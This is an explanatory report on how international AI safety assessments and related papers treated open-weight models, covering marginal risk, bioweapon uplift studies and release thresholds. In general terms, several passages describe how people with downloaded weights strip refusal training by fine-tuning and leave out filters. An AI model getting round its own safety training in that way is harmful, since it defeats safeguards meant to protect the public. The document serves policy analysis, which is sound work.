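# How international scientific AI safety assessments treated open-weight models, 2024–2026

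## What open-weight models are and how the international reports are made

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed-weight.

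Whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models is a long-running dispute in AI policy. Since 2024, an international group of scientists has addressed it in the International AI Safety Reports, a series of assessments backed by about 30 governments. The reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. They set out the evidence on the risks of these systems and ways to manage them, and leave the policy to governments.

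### What changes when anyone can download a model

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each weight is a number, and most weights set the strength of one connection. During training, a program feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights store what the network has learned, and a large model has many billions of them. The code needed to run the finished model is short by comparison and mostly standard. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second full report in the series (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing.

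Someone who uses a closed-weight model doesn't receive the model's weights. They send requests to servers that the company controls, where the model runs and produces an answer. The company can therefore filter requests and answers, keep records, close the accounts of people who abuse the service, and replace a flawed model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, users copy the weights to a computer they own or rent, and the developer has no further part in what happens.

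Many of the effects of releasing a model's weights are useful. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to another company. Researchers can inspect the model's internals and test it for flaws, whereas with a closed-weight model they are mostly limited to asking it questions. People who could never afford to train such a model can fine-tune one, which means training a finished model further on new data. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting and medical note-taking.

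Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but the effect of that training is stored in the weights, so someone with bad intentions who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning. Other safeguards, such as filters and account checks, are separate software that a downloader can leave out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

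The developer sees none of this and cannot take the model back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. If the developer publishes a corrected version, users don't have to install it. Özcan and colleagues consider licence terms a weak substitute for control. They give the example of Meta, whose licence explicitly prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted its models anyway.

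### The range from closed to open, and the term "open source"

Developers have more than two options. Bengio and colleagues lay out seven levels of access, with examples for most of them:

| Level of access | What people outside the company can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; the developer keeps the model to itself (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website (the image generator Midjourney v7) |
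| Programming interface | Send the model requests from their own software (Anthropic's Claude 4) |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their needs through the company's service (OpenAI's GPT-5) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1) |
| Weights, code and data, with restrictions | Also download the training code and data, within limits that the licence sets on use (BigScience's BLOOM) |
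| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use, modification or sharing |

The top four rows are closed-weight and the bottom three are open-weight. For misuse, the biggest difference is between the fourth and fifth rows, because from the fifth row on, no one can refuse a request. Outsiders can fine-tune a model in the fourth row too, but the company runs the training on machines it controls, so it can inspect the data and refuse the job.

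"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although people often use it for any downloadable model, as the interim report did in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues define an open-source model as one whose essential components, such as weights, source code, training data and documentation, are publicly downloadable on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Llama does not meet this definition because its licence is restrictive and Meta publishes the code for running the model but not for training it. BLOOM comes closer but still has limits on use. Experts have not settled which components a developer must release, or whether some restrictions on use are acceptable.

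The missing components matter for science, since nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data. They matter much less for misuse, because repurposing a model requires its weights rather than its training code or data. Özcan and colleagues therefore treat access to weights, more than licences or openness in general, as the pressing issue for governance.

### Who writes the reports, and who comments on them

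The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where thirty countries agreed to develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) provided the secretariat.

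*The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its inspiration. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the AI reports have no such step. Under the principles and procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including its wording.

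Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that the UK invited to Bletchley could nominate a member, and the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also have nominees. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the Chair decides. Members who still object to the near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government wrote these procedures for the interim report and the first full report, but its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still described the option of recording dissent. A dissenting note is therefore good evidence that a nominee disagreed, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of agreement because members choose whether to record their dissent.

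The writers are mostly academics and researchers at institutes and think tanks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full report, had 96 expert contributors, including panel members, and its writers "collectively had full discretion over its content". The second full report had a writing team of more than 30, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers under Bengio. Bengio and colleagues describe its review in two stages. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts they knew about, and then a consolidated draft went to the panel, senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate.

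Several of the companies that reviewed the reports have a financial interest in the question of open weights. Meta and the hosting platform Hugging Face commented on both full reports, as did Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose strongest models are closed-weight. OpenAI reviewed only the second. The Mozilla Foundation, a long-standing advocate of open software, was among the civil society reviewers both times. DeepSeek and Alibaba appear on neither list of reviewers, although Bengio and colleagues single out their models in describing how open-weight models caught up.

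The UK government published the first full report on a web page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), where it says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. This can only mean that they did not control it, since both sent comments and the writers accepted some of them. Much of the research the report cites also comes from companies. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk in their reference list beside every paper that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of authors from such companies.

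Governments that back the reports do not necessarily endorse their contents. The first full report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the Chair or the supporting governments, and the second has a slightly softer version. The backers have also changed. The 2025 panel had a member from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the 29 countries on the 2026 list.

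### Evidence without recommendations

The UK government's principles require the reports to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. The writers must state clearly where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. The principles allow sources that have not been peer-reviewed, on the grounds that the field moves too fast to require peer review for every source, but the writers must acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite.

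Because of the ban on recommendations, the writers cannot tell legislators what they most want to know about open-weight models, which is whether to permit the release of a given model. They can describe how easily people remove safeguards, how capable the best open-weight models are, who benefits from them and how solid the evidence is on each point. How much risk to accept in return for the benefits is a political judgement. In the 2026 report, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but that this depends on the risk tolerance of whoever decides.

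They sometimes go beyond description and give what most people would call advice. In the same chapter, they write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, "developers of open-weight models should not release models without ...". This advice is addressed to companies and does not propose a law.

Bengio stated in the first full report that its purpose was to identify risks and evaluate methods for reducing them, not to give a comprehensive account of AI's benefits. If the dangers of open weights take up more pages than the advantages, that is partly because of this purpose and should not be read as a verdict against open release.

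Much of the evidence on risk concerns misuse uplift, which is how much better a malicious person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available means, such as an internet search. Researchers measure it in uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the alternative. In a harmless example, if four in ten first-time bakers produce a decent loaf with a search engine and six in ten do so with a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is two more successful bakers in every ten. A related term, marginal risk, means the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and technologies already pose.

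### The documents, by date

The series consists of an interim report, two full reports and two Key Updates, which are short reports published between full editions. A United Nations panel has since published its own assessment.

- 17 May 2024: the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The UK government, in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), announced it the week before the AI Seoul Summit.
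- 29 January 2025: the first full report, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris that February.
- 15 October 2025: the first Key Update, on new capabilities and what they imply for risk.
- 25 November 2025: the second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, which is also available as the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).
- 3 February 2026: the second full report, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India.
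- 1 July 2026: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, from the United Nations.

The UN panel is a separate body with members from all five UN regions. Bengio, who leads the safety report, also co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel has a wider remit, including economic effects, human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio and colleagues had already narrowed the 2026 safety report to what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the panel's work.

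## May 2024: the interim report leaves the overall question open

*International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), the first document in the series, mentions open-weight models but does not assess them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts. Section 2.1, on how developers deploy finished models, distinguishes "closed-source" deployment, which lets the public use a system only through a limited interface, from "open-source" deployment, which makes the entire system available, including all the model's parameters. The examples are GPT-4 and Llama 3, respectively, though Llama is open-weight rather than open-source in the strict sense. The glossary has an entry for "weights" but none for "open-source". In practice, the report's statements about open-source models apply to any open-weight model.

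The interim report says that open-source models have advantages and disadvantages for reducing risk, that scientists are still discussing these, and that it does not cover them in detail. It also states in section 4.4.1 that it "does not provide an assessment of the overall impacts of open-source models".

Neither passage gives a reason. In his closing note, Bengio says the short time available forced difficult decisions about scope and left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly", but he does not name open models among them. He also lists subjects that he wants the next report to cover better, including the environment and unequal global access to AI, but not open models. The only panel member who recorded differing views was Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. He objected to the negative tone and asked for more on societal impacts and human rights, but he did not ask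 for an assessment of open models.

The interim report focused on AI at least as capable as the leading systems of the day, and the three it names (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra) were all closed-weight. This scope may be partly why the report left the overall question about open-weight models unresolved, although it does not say so.

### What section 4.4.1 claims, and on what basis

Section 4.4.1 covers seven technical factors that each contribute to several risks. One of them is speed: a new AI system can reach millions of users very quickly, so a fault or a harmful capability can soon have effects worldwide. The writers discuss open release in a single paragraph under this heading. They rely on two works. One is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which Seger and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023. The other is *On the Societal Impact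 of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor and colleagues, from 2024. ("Foundation model" is another term for a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.)

The interim report, citing Seger and colleagues, states that after an open release there is "no practical way to erase the model from the market" if it turns out to have faults or to help malicious users. This is because people can easily copy a model's file.

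The interim report then describes a benefit of open release, citing Kapoor and colleagues. Many more people, from more varied backgrounds, can look for faults, which can improve the understanding of risks and possible remedies. The claim is plausible, but the report's paragraph gives no figures on how many more faults people find this way, and outsiders find faults in closed-weight models too. Elsewhere, the report notes that research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, began with discoveries by ordinary users.

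The interim report adds that once someone has found a fault, developers or others can repair it and "encourage users to update to a new model version". It cites no source for this. Owners of downloaded copies can ignore the update, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model can impose one. However, the report points out that any new vulnerability in an imposed update also quickly reaches a large user base. ChatGPT, its example, had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch.

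The interim report cites Kapoor and colleagues for another benefit, which is variety. When many people customise a model, one version may have a flaw that the others lack. The report says only that other versions "may not share the same issues", and this caution is justified because customised versions start from the same weights, so a flaw in the original can survive in all of them.

Neither repair nor customisation remedies deliberate misuse, a point for which the interim report again cites Seger and colleagues. Repairs protect people who want a model to work properly. Someone who wants its harmful abilities has no reason to install a version without them, and can customise the model to make it more harmful.

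According to the interim report, how dangerous this is depends on the model's marginal risk compared with closed-weight models and with other technologies such as internet search. The point comes from Kapoor and colleagues, whose method for judging marginal risk had only recently entered the debate. The report's paragraph gives no estimate of that risk and refers readers to the chapter on malicious use.

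So the interim report's paragraph takes its claims about lasting danger from one work and the claims that temper them from the other. Both works have ties to the report. Two of Kapoor's co-authors, Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, belonged to the writing group, and two more, Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, were senior advisers. The Centre for the Governance of AI gave feedback on the report. Such ties are unsurprising in a small field and do not make the claims wrong. But the paragraph summarises two positions in an existing debate rather than reviewing the evidence widely.

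AI companies had no say in how the interim report presented the question of open-weight models. Bengio excluded private-sector representatives from this first round to avoid conflicts of interest, and invited companies to submit evidence only for the full report.

### Research access, competition and the global divide

Section 3.4 makes a stronger argument for openness, although it is about studying AI systems, not releasing them. The interim report notes that AI researchers have historically benefited from open methods, models and data, and that companies increasingly keep their best systems private. Without access to a model's parameters, researchers struggle to run certain attacks on it, interpret its internal workings or fine-tune it. Such work can reveal flaws that testers cannot find just by asking a chatbot questions.

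Publishing the weights only partly solves this problem. Researchers also need to know what data the developer used and how it built the system, and the interim report notes that developers rarely disclose all of this, even for open-source models.

Developers can also give researchers full access without releasing the weights to everyone. The interim report mentions proposals for "structured access", in which independent researchers and auditors work with the complete model inside a secure environment designed to prevent leaks. If this worked well, research needs would be a weaker argument for public release. But it depends on the developer's cooperation, and the report says companies often refuse independent auditors the access they need, whereas researchers can study a public model without permission.

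Two other common arguments for open release are that it spreads power among more companies and that it helps countries that cannot afford to train their own models. The interim report has a section on the concentration of power among companies and another on the AI divide between countries, but neither mentions open models.

The interim report's section on market concentration explains that the high cost of developing a leading model favours large technology companies. It warns that if many banks, for example, relied on the same model, one flaw could cause them all to make similar mistakes. Customised versions of an open model might not share a flaw, which would reduce this risk, but the section does not make this connection.

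The section on the global AI divide covers poorer countries' shortages of computing power, data, skilled workers and reliable electricity. An open-weight model would spare users there the cost of training one, but they would still need chips and electricity to run it, so it is unclear how much open release would narrow the divide. The interim report does not raise this question. The first full report, published eight months later, discussed both open release and the divide in its chapter on open-weight models.

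### The evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons

The interim report's findings on misuse concern general-purpose AI as a whole. They matter for open-weight models because the added danger of releasing a model's weights depends on what the model can help people do.

The interim report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber operations in a way that favoured attackers over defenders. Models could complete basic security exercises and narrow tasks, such as breaking into a highly insecure website, but failed at operations that required planning over many steps. The report said that better planning could give models more sophisticated abilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities at scale without human guidance. It also said that AI would help defenders find and fix weaknesses faster, though attackers could still strike before everyone had installed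 the fixes.

The interim report separates knowledge about biological weapons from the practical skill needed to make them. A model might help a malicious person find and understand information, but much of that information is already public, and the few available studies did not provide clear evidence that AI helped people obtain pathogens better than the internet did. Making and spreading a pathogen also takes laboratory skills that people traditionally learn through experience. The report found no studies of whether AI helps malicious people with practical laboratory work. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, because there was too little research.

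The interim report does note that specialised AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, are often widely available, which makes it hard to build meaningful safeguards into them. The same difficulty applies to general-purpose models that anyone can download, but the report does not extend the point to them.

### The RAND and OpenAI experiments

The conclusion about pathogens rested mainly on two experiments published within a week of each other in January 2024, one by the American research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI.

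*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) used a red-team exercise, in which experts play the part of an adversary. According to RAND's newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the teams posed as malicious non-state groups and planned a hypothetical attack in a realistic scenario. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people, and there were three additional teams. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts then scored how viable the plans were.

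Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between teams with a language model and teams without one. The plans of the teams with a model scored slightly lower, according to DailyAI, a news site. The models mostly produced information that was already on the internet. No team produced a plan that the experts thought likely to succeed.

OpenAI ran a randomised trial of its own model, GPT-4, for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They then answered questions covering the whole process of creating a biological threat. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave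 "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers, which was too small to be conclusive. It also said that dangerous biological information was relatively easy to find online without AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*.

The interim report describes this evidence as "mixed". More exactly, one experiment found a slight advantage for people with access to AI and the other a slight disadvantage, and either result could have been due to chance. The report cites RAND's 2024 publication in one passage and its 2023 predecessor in another, which could make the literature seem larger than it is. Its reference list marks OpenAI's study as the work of an AI company.

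### Why "no clear evidence" did not mean evidence of safety

An experiment that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. The chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If OpenAI split its 50 experts evenly, with 25 using GPT-4 and 25 using only the internet, a standard calculation shows that the comparison would have 80% power only if GPT-4 raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). With a benefit that large, the average expert with GPT-4 would do better than about 79% of the experts without it. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

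The RAND comparison had even less power, because its sample size was the number of teams. With 12 teams, an effect would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations to be detected reliably, even if half the teams had AI. An effect that large would mean that the average team with AI beat about 96% of the teams without it. Differences between the teams made an effect even harder to detect, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was on each team. They wanted future tests to include more models and more researchers.

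Two months before the interim report appeared, Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody should treat the two findings as conclusive. He saw the experiments mainly as guides to designing better ones.

Participants in both experiments also wrote plans and answers but did no laboratory work. A better written plan might not help someone who lacks the skills to carry it out, and a model that adds little to a written plan might still help when an experiment goes wrong. The RAND teams could not use printed material or the dark web, which real attackers could. The results also applied only to the models of the time, and Mouton warned that later models might close the gap in knowledge that these had not. The interim report's summary is similarly careful, describing future large-scale threats as barely assessed and hard to rule out.

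Neither experiment was designed to test open-weight models, but OpenAI's trial came closest. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) reports that the experts with access to AI used a research version of GPT-4 without its usual safeguards. Their position resembled that of someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and trained it to stop refusing requests. If one of the most capable models in the world gave experts so little measurable help in that form, a weaker open-weight model would probably not have given them more. The evidence therefore suggested that the open-weight models of early 2024 posed a low marginal risk for written tasks in biology, though the small samples made this uncertain.

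That conclusion is less reassuring for open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn after release. The interim report explains in section 2.2 that people often discover how to get better results from a model only after its release, for example by asking it to reason step by step, and that connecting a model to tools such as a web browser extends what it can do. Early tests can therefore underestimate a model's abilities. A company that discovers this about a closed-weight model can add safeguards or restrict access, but a reassuring test result for an open-weight model has to remain true after every improvement that anyone later makes to it.

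## The idea of marginal risk and how it entered the debate, 2023–2024

The two papers behind the interim report's paragraph on open release both accept that nobody can reverse a release, and neither claims that the open-weight models of 2023 were too dangerous to publish. They disagree mainly about what to do when nobody can yet measure how much danger the next model would add.

### The case for holding some models back

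In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that developers should not openly release some highly capable models, "at least not initially". They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits until then, but worried that future models might, for example, help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They did not predict how risky the next generation would be, but thought it prudent to prepare as if it could be capable enough to enable some of these harms.

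One objection is that publishing the code of ordinary software often improves security, because more people look for flaws. Seger and colleagues responded with questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The questions were whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on solutions, how good those solutions are, and how easily they reach users.

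Attackers can often find a flaw in ordinary software even when nothing has been published, but a patch usually removes it completely and automatic updates spread the patch. Repairs to AI models are slow and partial because researchers don't fully understand how the models work internally, and owners of downloaded copies can ignore them. Seger and colleagues concluded that open release of AI favours attackers more than open release of software does. They called this conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use.

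They also doubted that cost would stop many attackers. By their estimate, Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training its largest Llama 2 model, whereas running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt. Some attacks might need only a few good answers, such as one that identifies a serious flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

Seger and colleagues also argued that developers can achieve many of the benefits of open release in other ways. To get outside scrutiny, a company can let approved auditors download the model, release it in stages, or pay members of the public who report safety failures. OpenAI tried such payments and received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that its own testers had not already noticed. Seger and colleagues thought open release helped most with new applications of AI and less with progress at the frontier,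 where training a model cost $10–100 million. They argued that publishing weights gives software developers more influence over AI but gives the general public very little say in how companies behave. To give the public that say, they preferred regulation and citizens' assemblies.

These alternatives have weaknesses, some of which the authors acknowledge. A company that chooses its own auditors can choose friendly ones. Weights shared with a limited group can also leak. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later the weights were on the public internet.

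### The case for measuring the difference

"Marginal risk" became a common term in this debate over the winter of 2023–24. A December 2023 policy brief from Stanford researchers urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University. Several of those researchers then developed the idea with others in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024). Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities or non-profits, but some were from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI, which all have a stake in open models.

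The argument for measuring marginal risk starts with how researchers can study the same model and reach opposite conclusions. For example, an open model may give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Someone who tests only the model will find this alarming, but someone who also searches the internet may find the same information there. Unless both say what they are comparing the model with, they will misunderstand each other.

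To see how often earlier work had made such comparisons, Kapoor and colleagues chose one study of each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps of a full assessment. Only the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. Seger's paper was among the six that did not. Its discussion of cyberattacks did not cover how common or harmful malware attacks already were, and did not compare open models with internet search or with closed models whose safeguards an attacker had bypassed.

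Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it is not enough to show that open models add risk. Their own review covered only seven studies, one per topic, which is a small sample of the literature, and a study could qualify without having tried to compare open models with anything. Still, the gap they found was real and has lasted. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) states that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

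### The six steps, applied to finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their steps from threat modelling, a method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They applied the steps to two threats. One was the use of AI to search software automatically for flaws that an attacker could exploit:

1. *Identify the threat.* The assessor names the attackers, their resources and their method. Here they are lone hackers, small groups or state-backed teams that use a model to find weaknesses in other people's software.
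2. *Describe the existing risk without open models.* Attackers already had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Organisations can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and protect systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
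4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* The authors knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. When they showed one piece of flawed code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, both models found the problem. A company could in principle monitor its closed model for abuse, but attackers and defenders ask for flaws in much the same way.
5. *Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk.* Defenders can use language models too, to extend the reach of fuzzers or to explain what a suspicious file does.
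6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The assessment assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models will not dramatically shift the balance.

The assessment found that the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 was low, but this finding depends heavily on the assumptions in its last step. If a later model could find serious flaws faster than organisations repaired them, the assessor would have to start again.

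By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for the other threat, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, and anyone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and users can easily get around their safeguards. Several incidents with clear victims had already occurred. Kapoor and colleagues also saw no easy defence, so their method doesn't automatically favour open release.

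The paper acknowledges that its steps do not show how to weigh added risk against added benefit, so they cannot settle whether to release a model. It also acknowledges that the steps cover only known kinds of harm and exclude scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

The two papers broadly agree that the risks of open release should be compared with what attackers could do anyway. The first of the questions that Seger and colleagues borrowed, whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, is close to the idea of marginal risk. The papers differ mainly on the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues wanted more research where evidence was missing, and wanted policymakers to justify any heavy burden on open developers, so missing evidence tends to favour release on their view. Seger and colleagues emphasised that a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot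 take back a released one, which tends to favour delay while the evidence is poor.

People from both camps have worked on the international reports. Six of Kapoor's co-authors contributed to the interim report, including the four already mentioned and two senior advisers, Percy Liang and Dawn Song. Kapoor, Elizabeth Seger and Seger's co-author Ben Garfinkel joined the writing group for the first full report.

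### How small increments can add up

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose an attacker's harmful project has a 2% chance of success with internet search alone and a 3% chance with the best model already available. A developer wants to release an open model that would raise the chance to 3.4%.

Compared with existing models, the new model adds 0.4 percentage points, or four more successes in every 1,000 attempts. This is how much its release would raise the danger. Compared with internet search, it adds 1.4 points, or 14 more successes in every 1,000 attempts, which is how much AI as a whole has raised the danger.

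Now suppose that developers release ten open models in turn, that each adds another 0.4 points, and that attackers always use the newest:

| Best model available | Chance of success | Added since the previous model | Added compared with internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | 3.0% | – | 1.0 points |
| After release 1 | 3.4% | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| After release 2 | 3.8% | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
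| After release 3 | 4.2% | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |
| After release 10 | 7.0% | 0.4 points | 5.0 points |

A rule that allowed any release adding less than half a percentage point to the existing risk would allow all ten, even though attackers would end up succeeding more than twice as often as before the first release. If each model instead raised the chance of success by the same proportion as the first, which raised it from 3% to 3.4%, the final figure would be about 10.5%. Both calculations assume a constant number of attackers, though an easier method might attract more.

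The main objection to marginal risk as a standard for release is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model may look safe in such comparisons while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It also reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

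OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Any developer that compares its next model with those already available can now include all three in the baseline.

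Another problem with comparisons to competitors is that a company can add risk by weakening its safeguards even when a rival has already done so. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the institute behind Seger's paper, argues that such a change adds no risk only under certain conditions. Harm from bad health advice, for example, probably grows with the number of users, so a second careless company makes matters worse. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds that others doing the same is a poor excuse for endangering everyone's lives, and that developers should be coordinating to avoid building such systems at all.

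### A fixed baseline, absolute thresholds and better defences

One remedy is to compare every release with the same fixed point, such as the technology of 2023. In the invented example, a limit of 2 points above internet search would allow the first two releases and stop the third. But stopping one developer may achieve little. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, attackers will use that one with the same chance of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, notes that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also warns that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep", and treats the choice between the two approaches as unresolved.

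Another remedy is an absolute threshold, a level of danger that no open model may reach, whatever else is available. In the example, a ceiling of 4% would stop the same release as the fixed baseline did, since it is 2 points above the 2% for internet search. This avoids having to reconstruct what attackers could do before AI, but someone must defend the choice of 4% and find a way to measure it. Özcan and colleagues favour this general approach. They want developers to open a model only on credible evidence that they can control its risks, not because others have set a precedent. They also want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds. A threshold still works only if it binds most of the developers who could cross it.

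A different reply is that the example leaves out improvements in defence, which Kapoor and colleagues include in their fifth step. If better defences halve every attacker's chance of success while the ten models come out, the final figure is 3.5% instead of 7%, only slightly above the original 3%. More capable models do not have to lead to more successful attacks. But without the ten releases, the same defences would have cut the risk from 3% to 1.5%, so the releases still more than double it. Only defences that the releases themselves made possible should count in their favour.

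Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible way to judge what its release would change, provided that someone also tracks the total risk. A developer deciding whether to release its own model has little reason to track the total, so this is a natural job for governments or an international body.

### The US government's review of July 2024

The US government's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took up marginal risk two months after the interim report appeared, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for a review of open weights, for which the agency received 332 public comments. "Dual-use" here refers to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well,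 at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

NTIA reports in its *Background* chapter that commenters generally supported a marginal-risk approach. They included Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Some had a commercial interest in the outcome. GitHub, which hosts open models, argued that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

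NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater for dual-use models than for smaller AI models or other technologies, such as search engines.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

The last condition uses a baseline that changes over time. The agency chose this baseline because restrictions work best on models that nobody has released yet. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

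NTIA notes that people make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults with open models well below 10 billion parameters. Because of the condition about smaller models, what the agency counted as marginal leaves out much of the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest evidence, even though the agency's review discusses such images.

NTIA found little firm evidence on weapons and cyberattacks. It wrote in its *Public Safety* chapter that it "remains unclear" how much open models add to the information on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons that people can get from closed models or search engines. Yet in the same chapter it stated without qualification that no current model helped with such tasks more than public information on the internet did. That claim was too strong, because the RAND and OpenAI experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. NTIA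 thought the added risk of cyberattacks probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skills, and it expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and similar deception.

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, partly because a ban would also stop much of the research needed to settle the question. It acknowledged that if the government waited, proof of danger might arrive only after someone had built or released the dangerous model.

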